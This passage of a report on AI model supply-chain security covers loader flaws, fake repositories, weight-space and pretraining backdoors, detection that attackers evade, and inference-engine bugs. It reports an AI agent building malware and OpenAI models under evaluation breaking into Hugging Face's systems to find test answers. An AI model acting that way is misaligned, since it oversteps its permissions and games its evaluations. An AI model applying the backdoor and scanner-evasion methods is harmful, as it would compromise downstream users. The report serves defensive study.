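Switching to safetensors does not make a whole repository safe. *PickleBall* notes that publishers often keep the old pickle file next to the new one. An attacker can also alter the weights, which changes the model's behavior without adding any code. A safetensors file stores the weights but not the model's structure, so the loader has to read the structure from Python code or a configuration file, and an attacker can exploit either one.

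### Repositories that ship their own code

A standard model doesn't need to come with code, because the loader already includes the code to build it. Someone who invents a new kind of layer has to publish its Python code with the weights, or every user would have to write it themselves. In the Transformers library, this code runs only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same permissions as the user's own programs.

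*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. They are a small share of the total, since Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models at the time, but they include models as prominent as DeepSeek-R1. A company that wants to use one of these models has to trust the code, read it first, or choose another model.

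Attackers have used this route. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog described a supposed version of Meta's Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the malware. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

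### Configuration that names a function

Hydra, a Python library that Meta maintains, builds parts of a program from a text description that names each part and gives its settings. This lets model developers store a complicated structure in a text file. However, Hydra accepts the name of almost any function, including functions that run whatever code they receive.

In January 2026 Unit 42 reported that three libraries had passed text from downloaded models to Hydra without checking it. They were Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, built by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format, and the flaw in NeMo dated from 2020 or earlier. Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, which are safer, but an attacker could still have put code in the text describing the model.

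Unit 42 counted more than 100 Python libraries used by models on the hub, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Those libraries are not necessarily all vulnerable, because Hydra is dangerous only when the description comes from someone the user has no reason to trust, and many libraries may use it only for their own settings.

Hydra's maintainers added a warning to the documentation and wrote a list of blocked functions, but the list is easy to evade and had not yet appeared in a release. Each of the three libraries therefore needed its own fix. NeMo, for example, now checks what a name refers to and accepts only objects of the expected types. All three had fixes before Unit 42 published its findings, and the team had found no attacks by December 2025.

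### A flaw in Transformers itself

Transformers had a similar flaw, listed as CVE-2026-4372 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A model's configuration file could name a second repository on the hub, and the library would download Python code from there and run it. The feature was meant to load code that speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. The library did not check `trust_remote_code` first, so developers who had left that setting off got no protection or warning.

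The flaw was in the loader, so an attacker could have used it with a model in any weight format, including safetensors. The official record, huntr's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), rates it 7.8 out of 10 for severity and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Two days after publication, the US agency CISA added an entry that listed no known exploitation.

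Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, gives a narrower range than the official one. According to its *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection*, only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x were vulnerable, and only on machines that also had an optional package called kernels. This range is probably right, since Transformers could not download this kind of code before version 4.50.0. A security tool that relies on the official range would raise false alarms about older installations.

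Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 187 days before the fix, but an attacker could have reached far fewer installations. The attack required the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that period, and the user had to load a malicious model. The risk may still have been concentrated on valuable targets, as Pluto Security argues, because companies that run models on graphics chips are the most likely to install the package.

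Persuading people to download a malicious model file may not be hard. In May 2026, a malicious repository on Hugging Face reached the top of the site's trending list and got about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours, even though its victims had to start the harmful program by hand.

Hugging Face released a fix on March 4, 2026, within ten days of Pluto Security's report. One line in the release notes mentioned a security problem but did not give its severity. When the official record appeared 81 days later, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly installs, or 7 to 8 million downloads. Unlike with Hydra, one repair in a shared loader can protect the users of every model on the hub, but only if they know they need to upgrade.

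### Repeated failures of the same safeguard

CVE-2026-4372 was one of several flaws that bypassed a setting meant to make loading safe. In April 2025, PyTorch had disclosed one that let a malicious file run code even in weights-only mode. Another 2026 flaw in Transformers affected LightGlue, an image-matching model. Even if a user refused remote code, the model's configuration could override the refusal, according to OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026).

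Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which gets about 7 million downloads a month, had three such flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces them to one design choice. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could make the check miss code that the loader would find. Version 0.38.0, released on May 1, moved the check to the point where the code loads.

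CERT/CC, a vulnerability center at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to disk before asking whether the user trusted it. The file does not run if the user declines, but it stays in the cache, where a later load might pick it up. No patch was available when CERT/CC published the warning on September 1. A team that had upgraded to 5.3.0 to fix CVE-2026-4372 therefore still had this less serious problem.

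### How many models still use pickle

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3 percent) contained at least one model file that relied on pickle. Their publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

This share covers only new, popular repositories, so it leaves out older models that people still use. *PickleBall* looked at popular repositories of all ages and found that monthly downloads of those with pickle files were still rising in 2025. Neither result shows how often a pickle file runs, because a repository may also include a safetensors version, which the loader may use instead.

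### How accurate the scanners are

Hugging Face scans pickle files for suspicious functions and shows the result next to each file. In the repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, it had labeled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used an ordinary Python function for looking up part of an object. The scanner flagged the function by name because attackers can use it too.

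The researchers then tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Their published miss rates leave out files that a scanner could not read. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, counts those files as missed.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed, of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 16 |
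| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 7 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 10 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0 |

In this test, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious file it could read. A team that also refused the unreadable files would have missed nothing. But if one model in a thousand were malicious, PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless models for each malicious one, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading them.

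DITTO's results look much better, but its developers chose the test files. The set includes two attacks they designed to exploit a blind spot in existing scanners, and the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had already labeled "unsafe". DITTO also depends on a language model to judge what a file does. When the researchers substituted GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

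None of these tests covers the Hydra problem, because the dangerous text is in a model's description, not in a pickle file. Unit 42 noted that Hugging Face did not flag NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe and did not make their metadata easy to inspect.

### Flagged models in public code

A warning on the hub helps only if developers act on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines whether they do, starting with 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by January 2026 in a database run by the security company Protect AI. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned versions and apps.

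| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

More than a fifth of the flagged models appear in public code, though code that mentions a model may not load it. The most frequently mentioned is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The second classifies text as positive or negative and appears in 449 repositories. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned versions have moved to safetensors.

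The second part of the study looked at what developers do with these models. Nguyen and colleagues converted each of 1,156 non-test Python files into a graph of how information moves through the program, then used an algorithm to find recurring patterns around the model's name. In some patterns the name goes straight into a loading function, while in others it passes through variables or other functions first. None of the patterns included a check of the model file's hash or publisher.

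This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but weaker evidence that nobody makes them, because the method detects frequent patterns and would miss a precaution that only a few projects take. A company might also check a model once, before its code runs, and the graphs would not show that.

The researchers also identified 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its reported flaw, and judged 553 of them vulnerable. That count is probably too high because it includes calls to PyTorch's loading function that did not specify weights-only mode, which current versions use by default. The clearest cases are 48 places where developers explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code` for a flagged model.

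A flag also means only that a file broke a scanner's rules. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an object detector with 100 direct derivatives, almost a quarter of the 419. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that all three older scanners had flagged and found it harmless. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured how widely developers use flagged models, but not how many of those models are malicious, and that number could be very small.

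Projects built on Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and other frameworks often fetched the flagged models through the same few Hugging Face download functions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these functions warn developers who request a flagged model. This single change would reach users of many frameworks, but if the warnings relied on a scanner as prone to false alarms as PickleScan, most would be about harmless files.

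## When the hub delivers a different model

A loader that accepts only safetensors files and refuses custom code can still load the wrong model if the hub sends it one. Most programs request a model by publisher and name, with a line such as `from_pretrained("acme/translator")`. Hugging Face finds the translator repository under the acme account and sends its latest revision. The developer is trusting that acme is still the same publisher, that nobody else can use acme's account, that the latest change was a good one, and that Hugging Face sends the files acme uploaded.

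### Names that strangers can register

npm reserves the names of deleted packages, but Hugging Face did not do this for deleted accounts. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report from Unit 42, found that once a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the name. The new owner could then create a repository with the old model's name, and programs that still asked for the old model would get the new owner's files.

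If a publisher deletes its account, those programs stop with an error until someone takes the name, so their developers may notice. A transfer is more dangerous because the developers never see an error. Suppose a larger company buys acme, moves the translator to its own account and deletes acme's. Hugging Face redirects requests for `acme/translator` to the new address, so programs keep working. If a stranger then registers acme and uploads a model called translator, the redirect stops and those programs get the stranger's model.

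The problem also affected cloud companies' model catalogues. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, and both listed models whose publishers no longer had accounts. Google's catalogue marked some of these models as verified. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered a vacant account name, uploaded a model that contained their own code, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment that ran the model. On Google's service this was an isolated container with limited permissions, while on Microsoft's it gave them an initial point of access to the customer's cloud account. They removed the code afterwards.

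A customer who picked one of these models from Google's catalogue might never have visited Hugging Face. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for abandoned models, and it now blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar fix at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

They also found thousands of public GitHub repositories that referred to models under vacant names, including some well-known projects. Some references were in documentation or example notebooks, so fewer working programs were probably at risk. Legit Security, which reported the same weakness separately, cites a vulnerable project with more than 250,000 downloads. It also repeats Hugging Face's official advice to pin a specific revision. The new owner's repository does not contain that revision, so the download fails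 instead of delivering a stranger's model.

### An imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

The malicious repository that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. OpenAI had released the real model in April, according to The Hacker News (2026). The real model was at openai/privacy-filter and the fake one at Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

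The security company HiddenLayer discovered the fake. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake repository's description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script. Their names referred to popular model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

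All but ten of the fake's 667 likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer considers both the likes and the 244,000 downloads almost certainly inflated. The download count is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims, but it may have helped attract them, since a high position on the trending list makes a model look legitimate.

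Programs that already asked for openai/privacy-filter were unaffected, since impersonation endangers people who are still choosing a model. The people at risk from a reused name are those who chose the model long ago. Pinning does not help someone who has picked an impostor, because they would pin the impostor's files.

### Who can change the files

Someone who steals a publisher's write-access token can replace a model's files under the publisher's own name. Attackers did something similar on PyPI, where they used LiteLLM's credentials to publish malicious releases.

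An attacker may also be able to imitate an account that publishers trust. Hugging Face had a bot that converted models to another file format and offered the converted versions to the models' owners. HiddenLayer found that an attacker could pose as this bot and request changes to any repository on the site. An owner would presumably still have had to accept the change, but a routine request from the platform's own bot would not have looked suspicious.

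Accounts that repackage other people's models, such as lmstudio-community, are another risk. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a repackager can change what a model does without changing its weights. A chat template is a small piece of code, supplied with the model, that puts the conversation into the format used in the model's training. An altered template could add hidden instructions whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and comparing the weights with the original would not reveal the change.

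### Revisions that change without notice

A program that does not pin a revision gets any change to a model the next time it checks the hub, whether the change comes from the publisher or a thief. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel measured how often code leaves the revision unpinned. They found 1,668 repositories that used Hugging Face's Transformers library among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, then ran an automated scan to check whether the code named an exact commit hash when it requested models, tokenizers, datasets and other files.

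Only two repositories were safe. Another 48 were partly safe, presumably because they pinned some requests but not others, and the remaining 1,618 (97 percent) were unsafe. The scan flagged 15,320 files in total.

The scan also counted a request for a named version, such as v1.0.0, as unsafe, because a model's owner on Hugging Face can move that name to different files. On npm, nobody can publish different code under an old version number. A commit hash on Hugging Face always refers to the same files.

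Packages that depended on LiteLLM did better, with 9 percent requiring one exact safe version. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model users, because a package had to pin only LiteLLM, while a repository in the scan apparently had to pin every file it requested. But two in 1,668 is so low that exact pinning of models must be rare in public code.

The share of deployed systems that would load a replaced model may be lower than 97 percent. Public repositories include tutorials and demonstrations that nobody runs in production. A general-purpose tool cannot pin a model that its users choose. Some of the flagged requests may be harmless, because the function that downloads models also loads them from local folders, where there is no revision to pin. A company may also keep its own copies of the models it uses, which a scan of public code would not detect.

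Even an honest publisher can cause trouble for an unpinned program. If acme improves its translator, a company that tested the old version will start using the new one without testing it.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Users also have to trust Hugging Face itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into its production systems while looking for answers to a test. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

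Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company released a fuller account on July 27. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruders had also reached an internal database, production clusters, a small number of source code repositories and five customer datasets, and had obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to its code and no unauthorized packages or container images among those it had shipped.

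In its first statement, the company said it had "verified clean" its own packages and container images, but it reported only "no evidence of tampering" for public models, datasets and apps. The second finding is weaker because the company can check its own packages against their source code but has no such source for the millions of models that other people trained. For those, it has to look for unexplained changes in its records, so the result depends on how complete those records are.

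Other findings had similar limits. For example, Hugging Face found that the intruders had not written to its database from the machines it examined, but this excludes any machines it did not examine. Still, the conclusion that nobody altered a public model is probably correct, because the intruders wanted test answers and altering models would not have helped them get any. An intruder with similar access and a different aim might have tried to alter one, and the July findings cannot show how quickly Hugging Face would have noticed.

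### Why altered weights are harder to find than altered code

After Andres Freund reported the xz backdoor, other programmers could compare the release archives with the public source code and work out what the extra parts did. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, because the differences between two versions are just a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the change was for.

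Programmers can also check some software with a reproducible build, in which they compile the public source and confirm that the result is identical to the published file. Checking a model this way would require its training data, its training code and enough computing power to retrain it. Most downloads in 2025 were of models without published training data. Even with the data, small differences in how graphics chips round and order their calculations can produce different weights.

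The remaining option is to test how the model behaves, but an attacker can give it a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a secret trigger. Bulut (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that such testing finds the backdoor only if a test input includes the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, such sequences. A tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all.

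### A backdoor in 0.0002 percent of a model

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002 percent. The modified model produced a short marker word when it received the trigger. The procedure took 332 seconds.

Tanveer then compared the altered model with the original on eight ordinary prompts. At each position in a prompt, a language model gives every token a probability of coming next. If p is a token's probability in the original and q its probability in the altered model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the models agree exactly. The divergence averaged 0.000015, and both models had the same most likely token at every position tested. Two copies of an older model, GPT-2,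 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed had a divergence of 0.0566, thousands of times greater.

Eight prompts are too few to show that the altered model behaves normally in general. The side effect also isn't always so small. When Tanveer altered GPT-2, the divergence was 0.926, far above the study's limit of 0.01. The marker word was harmless, but in separate experiments, altered models produced text formatted as a request to use a tool, such as a program that sends email. Whether such a request is carried out depends on the permissions and checks around the model.

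Tanveer contrasts the 332 seconds with the two years of social engineering behind the xz backdoor, and calls the comparison illustrative. Jia Tan spent most of those two years gaining the authority to publish releases, and an attacker who has altered a model still needs a way to get people to download it, such as a stolen account, a vacant name or a convincing imitation.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

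Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model before using it, but a backdoor can survive the extra training. Keita Kurita and colleagues showed this in 2020, and several 2026 experiments with newer models had the same result.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input, rather than a particular word, triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's private instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model for an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

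A backdoor can also enter earlier, through the text a base model learns from. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1 percent of that text survived three further stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs at every stage. One of the researchers' two designs for the poisoned text produced a much weaker backdoor.

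Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied ordinary backdoors in models that use tools, and found that later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. But Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that attackers can deliberately make backdoors more persistent in models adapted for programming work. They also found that a backdoor may last longer if it is strong at the start and if the developer's training pushes the weights in a compatible direction.

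A backdoor in a popular base model would therefore probably survive in only some of its descendants. The owner of a descendant could not tell from its ordinary test scores whether it still had the backdoor.

### How well detection works

An exact copy of a model is easy to check against a trusted original, because changing even one weight changes the file's hash. A fine-tuned model is harder to check because its weights are supposed to differ from those of the base model, so a detector has to separate a hidden change from the intended ones.

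Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistic calculated from the weights to rank every token by how likely it is to be part of a trigger. Bulut used a script to list the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most, then gave a language model the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a simple classifier to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. Tanveer's scanner combined several kinds of evidence, including tests that ran the model, and did not always need the original for comparison.

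| Study | Models examined | Backdoored models detected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer | 22 models, 5 of them backdoored | 4 of 5 | Labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious" |
| Khilar | Fine-tuned versions of two small models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 16 when the attacker adapted |
| Bulut | Fully fine-tuned versions of one small model | 40 of 47 | Detected no backdoored adapters |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters for three models | All | Had to learn from labeled examples |

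Tanveer's scanner labeled four models "backdoored" and was right each time. It labeled the other 18 "suspicious", but only one of those had a backdoor, so a company could use the scanner to reject some models but not to approve any.

The perfect score for adapters shows that backdoors can leave a clear pattern in the weights, but it is less informative about an attacker who knows what the detector looks for. In Khilar's experiment, such an attacker kept the backdoor out of the part of the model that the scan checked and filled that part with changes of a normal size. The scan then failed on all 16 models, and in the eight where the filling was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better scan might recover the trigger. But an attacker can run any public scanner on a model before uploading it and keep adjusting the model until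 it passes.

Reading the weights may also work best when combined with other tests. The language model in Bulut's study was not demonstrably better than a short script that read the same list of tokens. The language model found more backdoors when it read the results of a low-compute test that ran the model being checked.

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments. The malicious repositories that HiddenLayer and JFrog found on Hugging Face in 2026 used ordinary programs that steal passwords and keys. These programs benefit the attacker immediately, even if the victim never deploys the model. Attackers may have had little reason to alter weights so far, but detection is so unreliable that the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

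## When a shared inference engine changes what a model does

Two companies can run identical copies of a model's weights and still get different behavior. The inference engine prepares the text the model reads, does the model's arithmetic and turns the results back into words, and a mistake in any of these steps can change the answers. Unlike the xz backdoor, these mistakes can happen without an attacker, and they tend to leave the service running. Installs failed at once when left-pad disappeared, but wherever a faulty engine runs, users get ordinary-looking answers that are a little worse than they should be.

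### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where a parcel is, and the model can use a tool that looks up orders. The engine first applies the model's chat template to the conversation, and the tokenizer turns the resulting text into numbered tokens. Kernels, small programs that each do one piece of the model's arithmetic on a graphics chip, then compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine uses those scores to pick a token, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A parser then searches the answer for a tool call, and if there is one, the shop's software looks up the parcel.

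vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer first ran Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced almost 1,300 valid tool calls and vLLM produced 218. There were three faults, none of them in the weights. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those template settings that the model's code explicitly declared, and it dropped one that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model often just continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template then pasted the list's code into the prompt. The third fault was in the parser, which discarded a tool call labeled "search:2" because it expected the label to begin with "functions". After Moonshot corrected its template, the number of valid calls rose to about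 1,000.

Default settings can matter just as much. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, solved 78.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems in Transformers but only 61.9 percent in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. One cause was Ollama's default repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty presumably hurts mathematics because a worked solution has to repeat its numbers. Switching it off raised the result by 11.7 points. Ollama also added a start-of-text token to prompts, even when set to leave them unchanged, and removing that token raised the result by 7.4 points in a separate test.

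The arithmetic can differ too, because a computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If it keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, since each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Engines add in different orders, and a single engine may change its order when it handles more requests at once, as *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) explains. These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may change. After Pape and colleagues aligned the prompts and defaults, individual optimizations still moved some scores by up to 3.5 points, in no consistent direction.

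The number of requests an engine handles together (the batch size) seems to make little difference to whether a model refuses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 31,410 scored answers from three small models under different batch conditions. Of 63 apparent changes checked by hand, 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. Across a wider set of 15 models, 159 answers changed from complying to refusing and 81 changed the other way. vLLM has a mode that makes results independent of the batch. On 55 answers already found to be sensitive to batch conditions, this mode reduced changes from 22 to 0.

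Some companies monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that read its internal activity. A probe that reads the model's own output can give a different classification if the engine produces different text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) recommends that companies use batch-independent processing or measure how often the classifications change.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began complaining that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, September 2025), an unusually detailed account of such faults, traced the problem to three bugs that overlapped in time. Claude runs on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and the bugs affected different models on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

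The first bug began on August 5 and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong server. The peak on Amazon's cloud service was 0.18 percent.

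The second bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips. From August 25, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers.

The third bug was in XLA, the compiler that translates a model's operations into instructions for Google's chips. When Claude produces a token, the engine samples from only the most probable candidates, typically enough to cover 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate search for these candidates, which at worst should have missed a few unlikely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the search returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

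An earlier workaround had hidden this bug in the approximate search. Anthropic added it in December 2024 for a different problem. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two operations could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed the search bug, which depended on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

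The compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic did not say what share of requests was affected. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the problem as resolved on September 9 and added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. The company then switched to an exact search, which is slightly less efficient. XLA is a shared component, so other companies that used the same operation on Google's chips could have had the same bug, though Anthropic named none that did.

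Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout, but they "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

Small faults are hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and a bug affects 0.8 percent of requests and turns half of those answers from right to wrong. The score falls by 0.4 percentage points. Two standard errors of a test with n questions are 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), so the test needs about 40,000 questions before a drop that size can be distinguished from chance. A benchmark that bypasses the normal routing would miss the first bug. Anthropic said it would now run evaluations continuously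 on its production systems.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who thought this response relied too much on evaluations and noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one function at a time. The criticism is fair for the approximate search, since a test could have compared its results with those of an exact search. But that bug depended on batch size and neighboring operations, so a simple test might have passed. No test of a single function would have caught the routing error. In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem, about three problems caused by changes to the Claude Code product, not the engine. Its internal evaluations had missed all three as well, according to InfoQ (2026).

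### The same model from different vendors

Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K2's weights, so many companies sell access to the model. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each vendor and checked whether the resulting tool calls had the required format. It also tested vLLM and SGLang on their own. The table gives the share of valid tool calls on November 15, 2025, for two versions of the model and a selection of services.

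| Service or engine | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| Novita | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM alone | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang alone | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Atlas Cloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

On K2-0905, Atlas Cloud, Together, Baseten and Volcengine all scored between 72.0 and 72.9 percent, just below the two engines. Four companies with unrelated bugs would be unlikely to score within a point of each other, so they probably ran one of these engines with little modification. This remains a guess because commercial services often do not reveal which engine they run. The vLLM article also suggests that the engine lacked an equivalent of the Enforcer, a component of Moonshot's service that prevents the model from calling tools the request did not offer.

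A model can also format its tool calls correctly but make them at the wrong time. Every tool call from the vendor Groq was valid, but Groq's version of K2-0905 often called a tool when Moonshot's did not, or the reverse. Groq's F1 score, which measures this agreement with Moonshot, was 69.5 percent, and Nebius's was 50.6 percent. Moonshot considers 80 percent acceptable because its own service averaged 84 percent when it repeated the test. Moonshot competes with these vendors and chose the tests, but it published its method and half of the test set, so the vendors can check the results.

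In 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of checks with its newer model, Kimi K2.6. The checks include a mathematics test with very long answers, which can expose memory and compression faults that a short test misses. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls differences between Moonshot's service and other vendors' "widespread", but gives scores only for Moonshot's. Moonshot also works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults in the engines themselves, and one such fix can help every vendor that upgrades. Nvidia's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* illustrates the possible gain. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 tool-call tests on Dynamo, Nvidia's serving software, and Dynamo itself caused 21 of the failures. With a later version, only two tests failed, neither because of Dynamo.

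Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, found similar gaps in August when it ran the official weights of three open models on its own servers and compared the results with those from commercial services. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 37 percent on a tool-calling test on the firm's servers, but only 22 percent on some services. The worst services for GLM-5.2 got half the firm's own score or less on difficult science questions because they cut off the model's answers before it had finished reasoning. Most services that offered DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the firm's results, so large gaps are avoidable.

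The research group Epoch AI found an even wider range for an older model, GLM-4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the model scored about 80 percent with some vendors and below 40 percent with others, according to The Decoder. By comparison, when Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling randomness for gpt-oss on the same questions, the average scores stayed between 74 and 80 percent.

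### Compression and refusals

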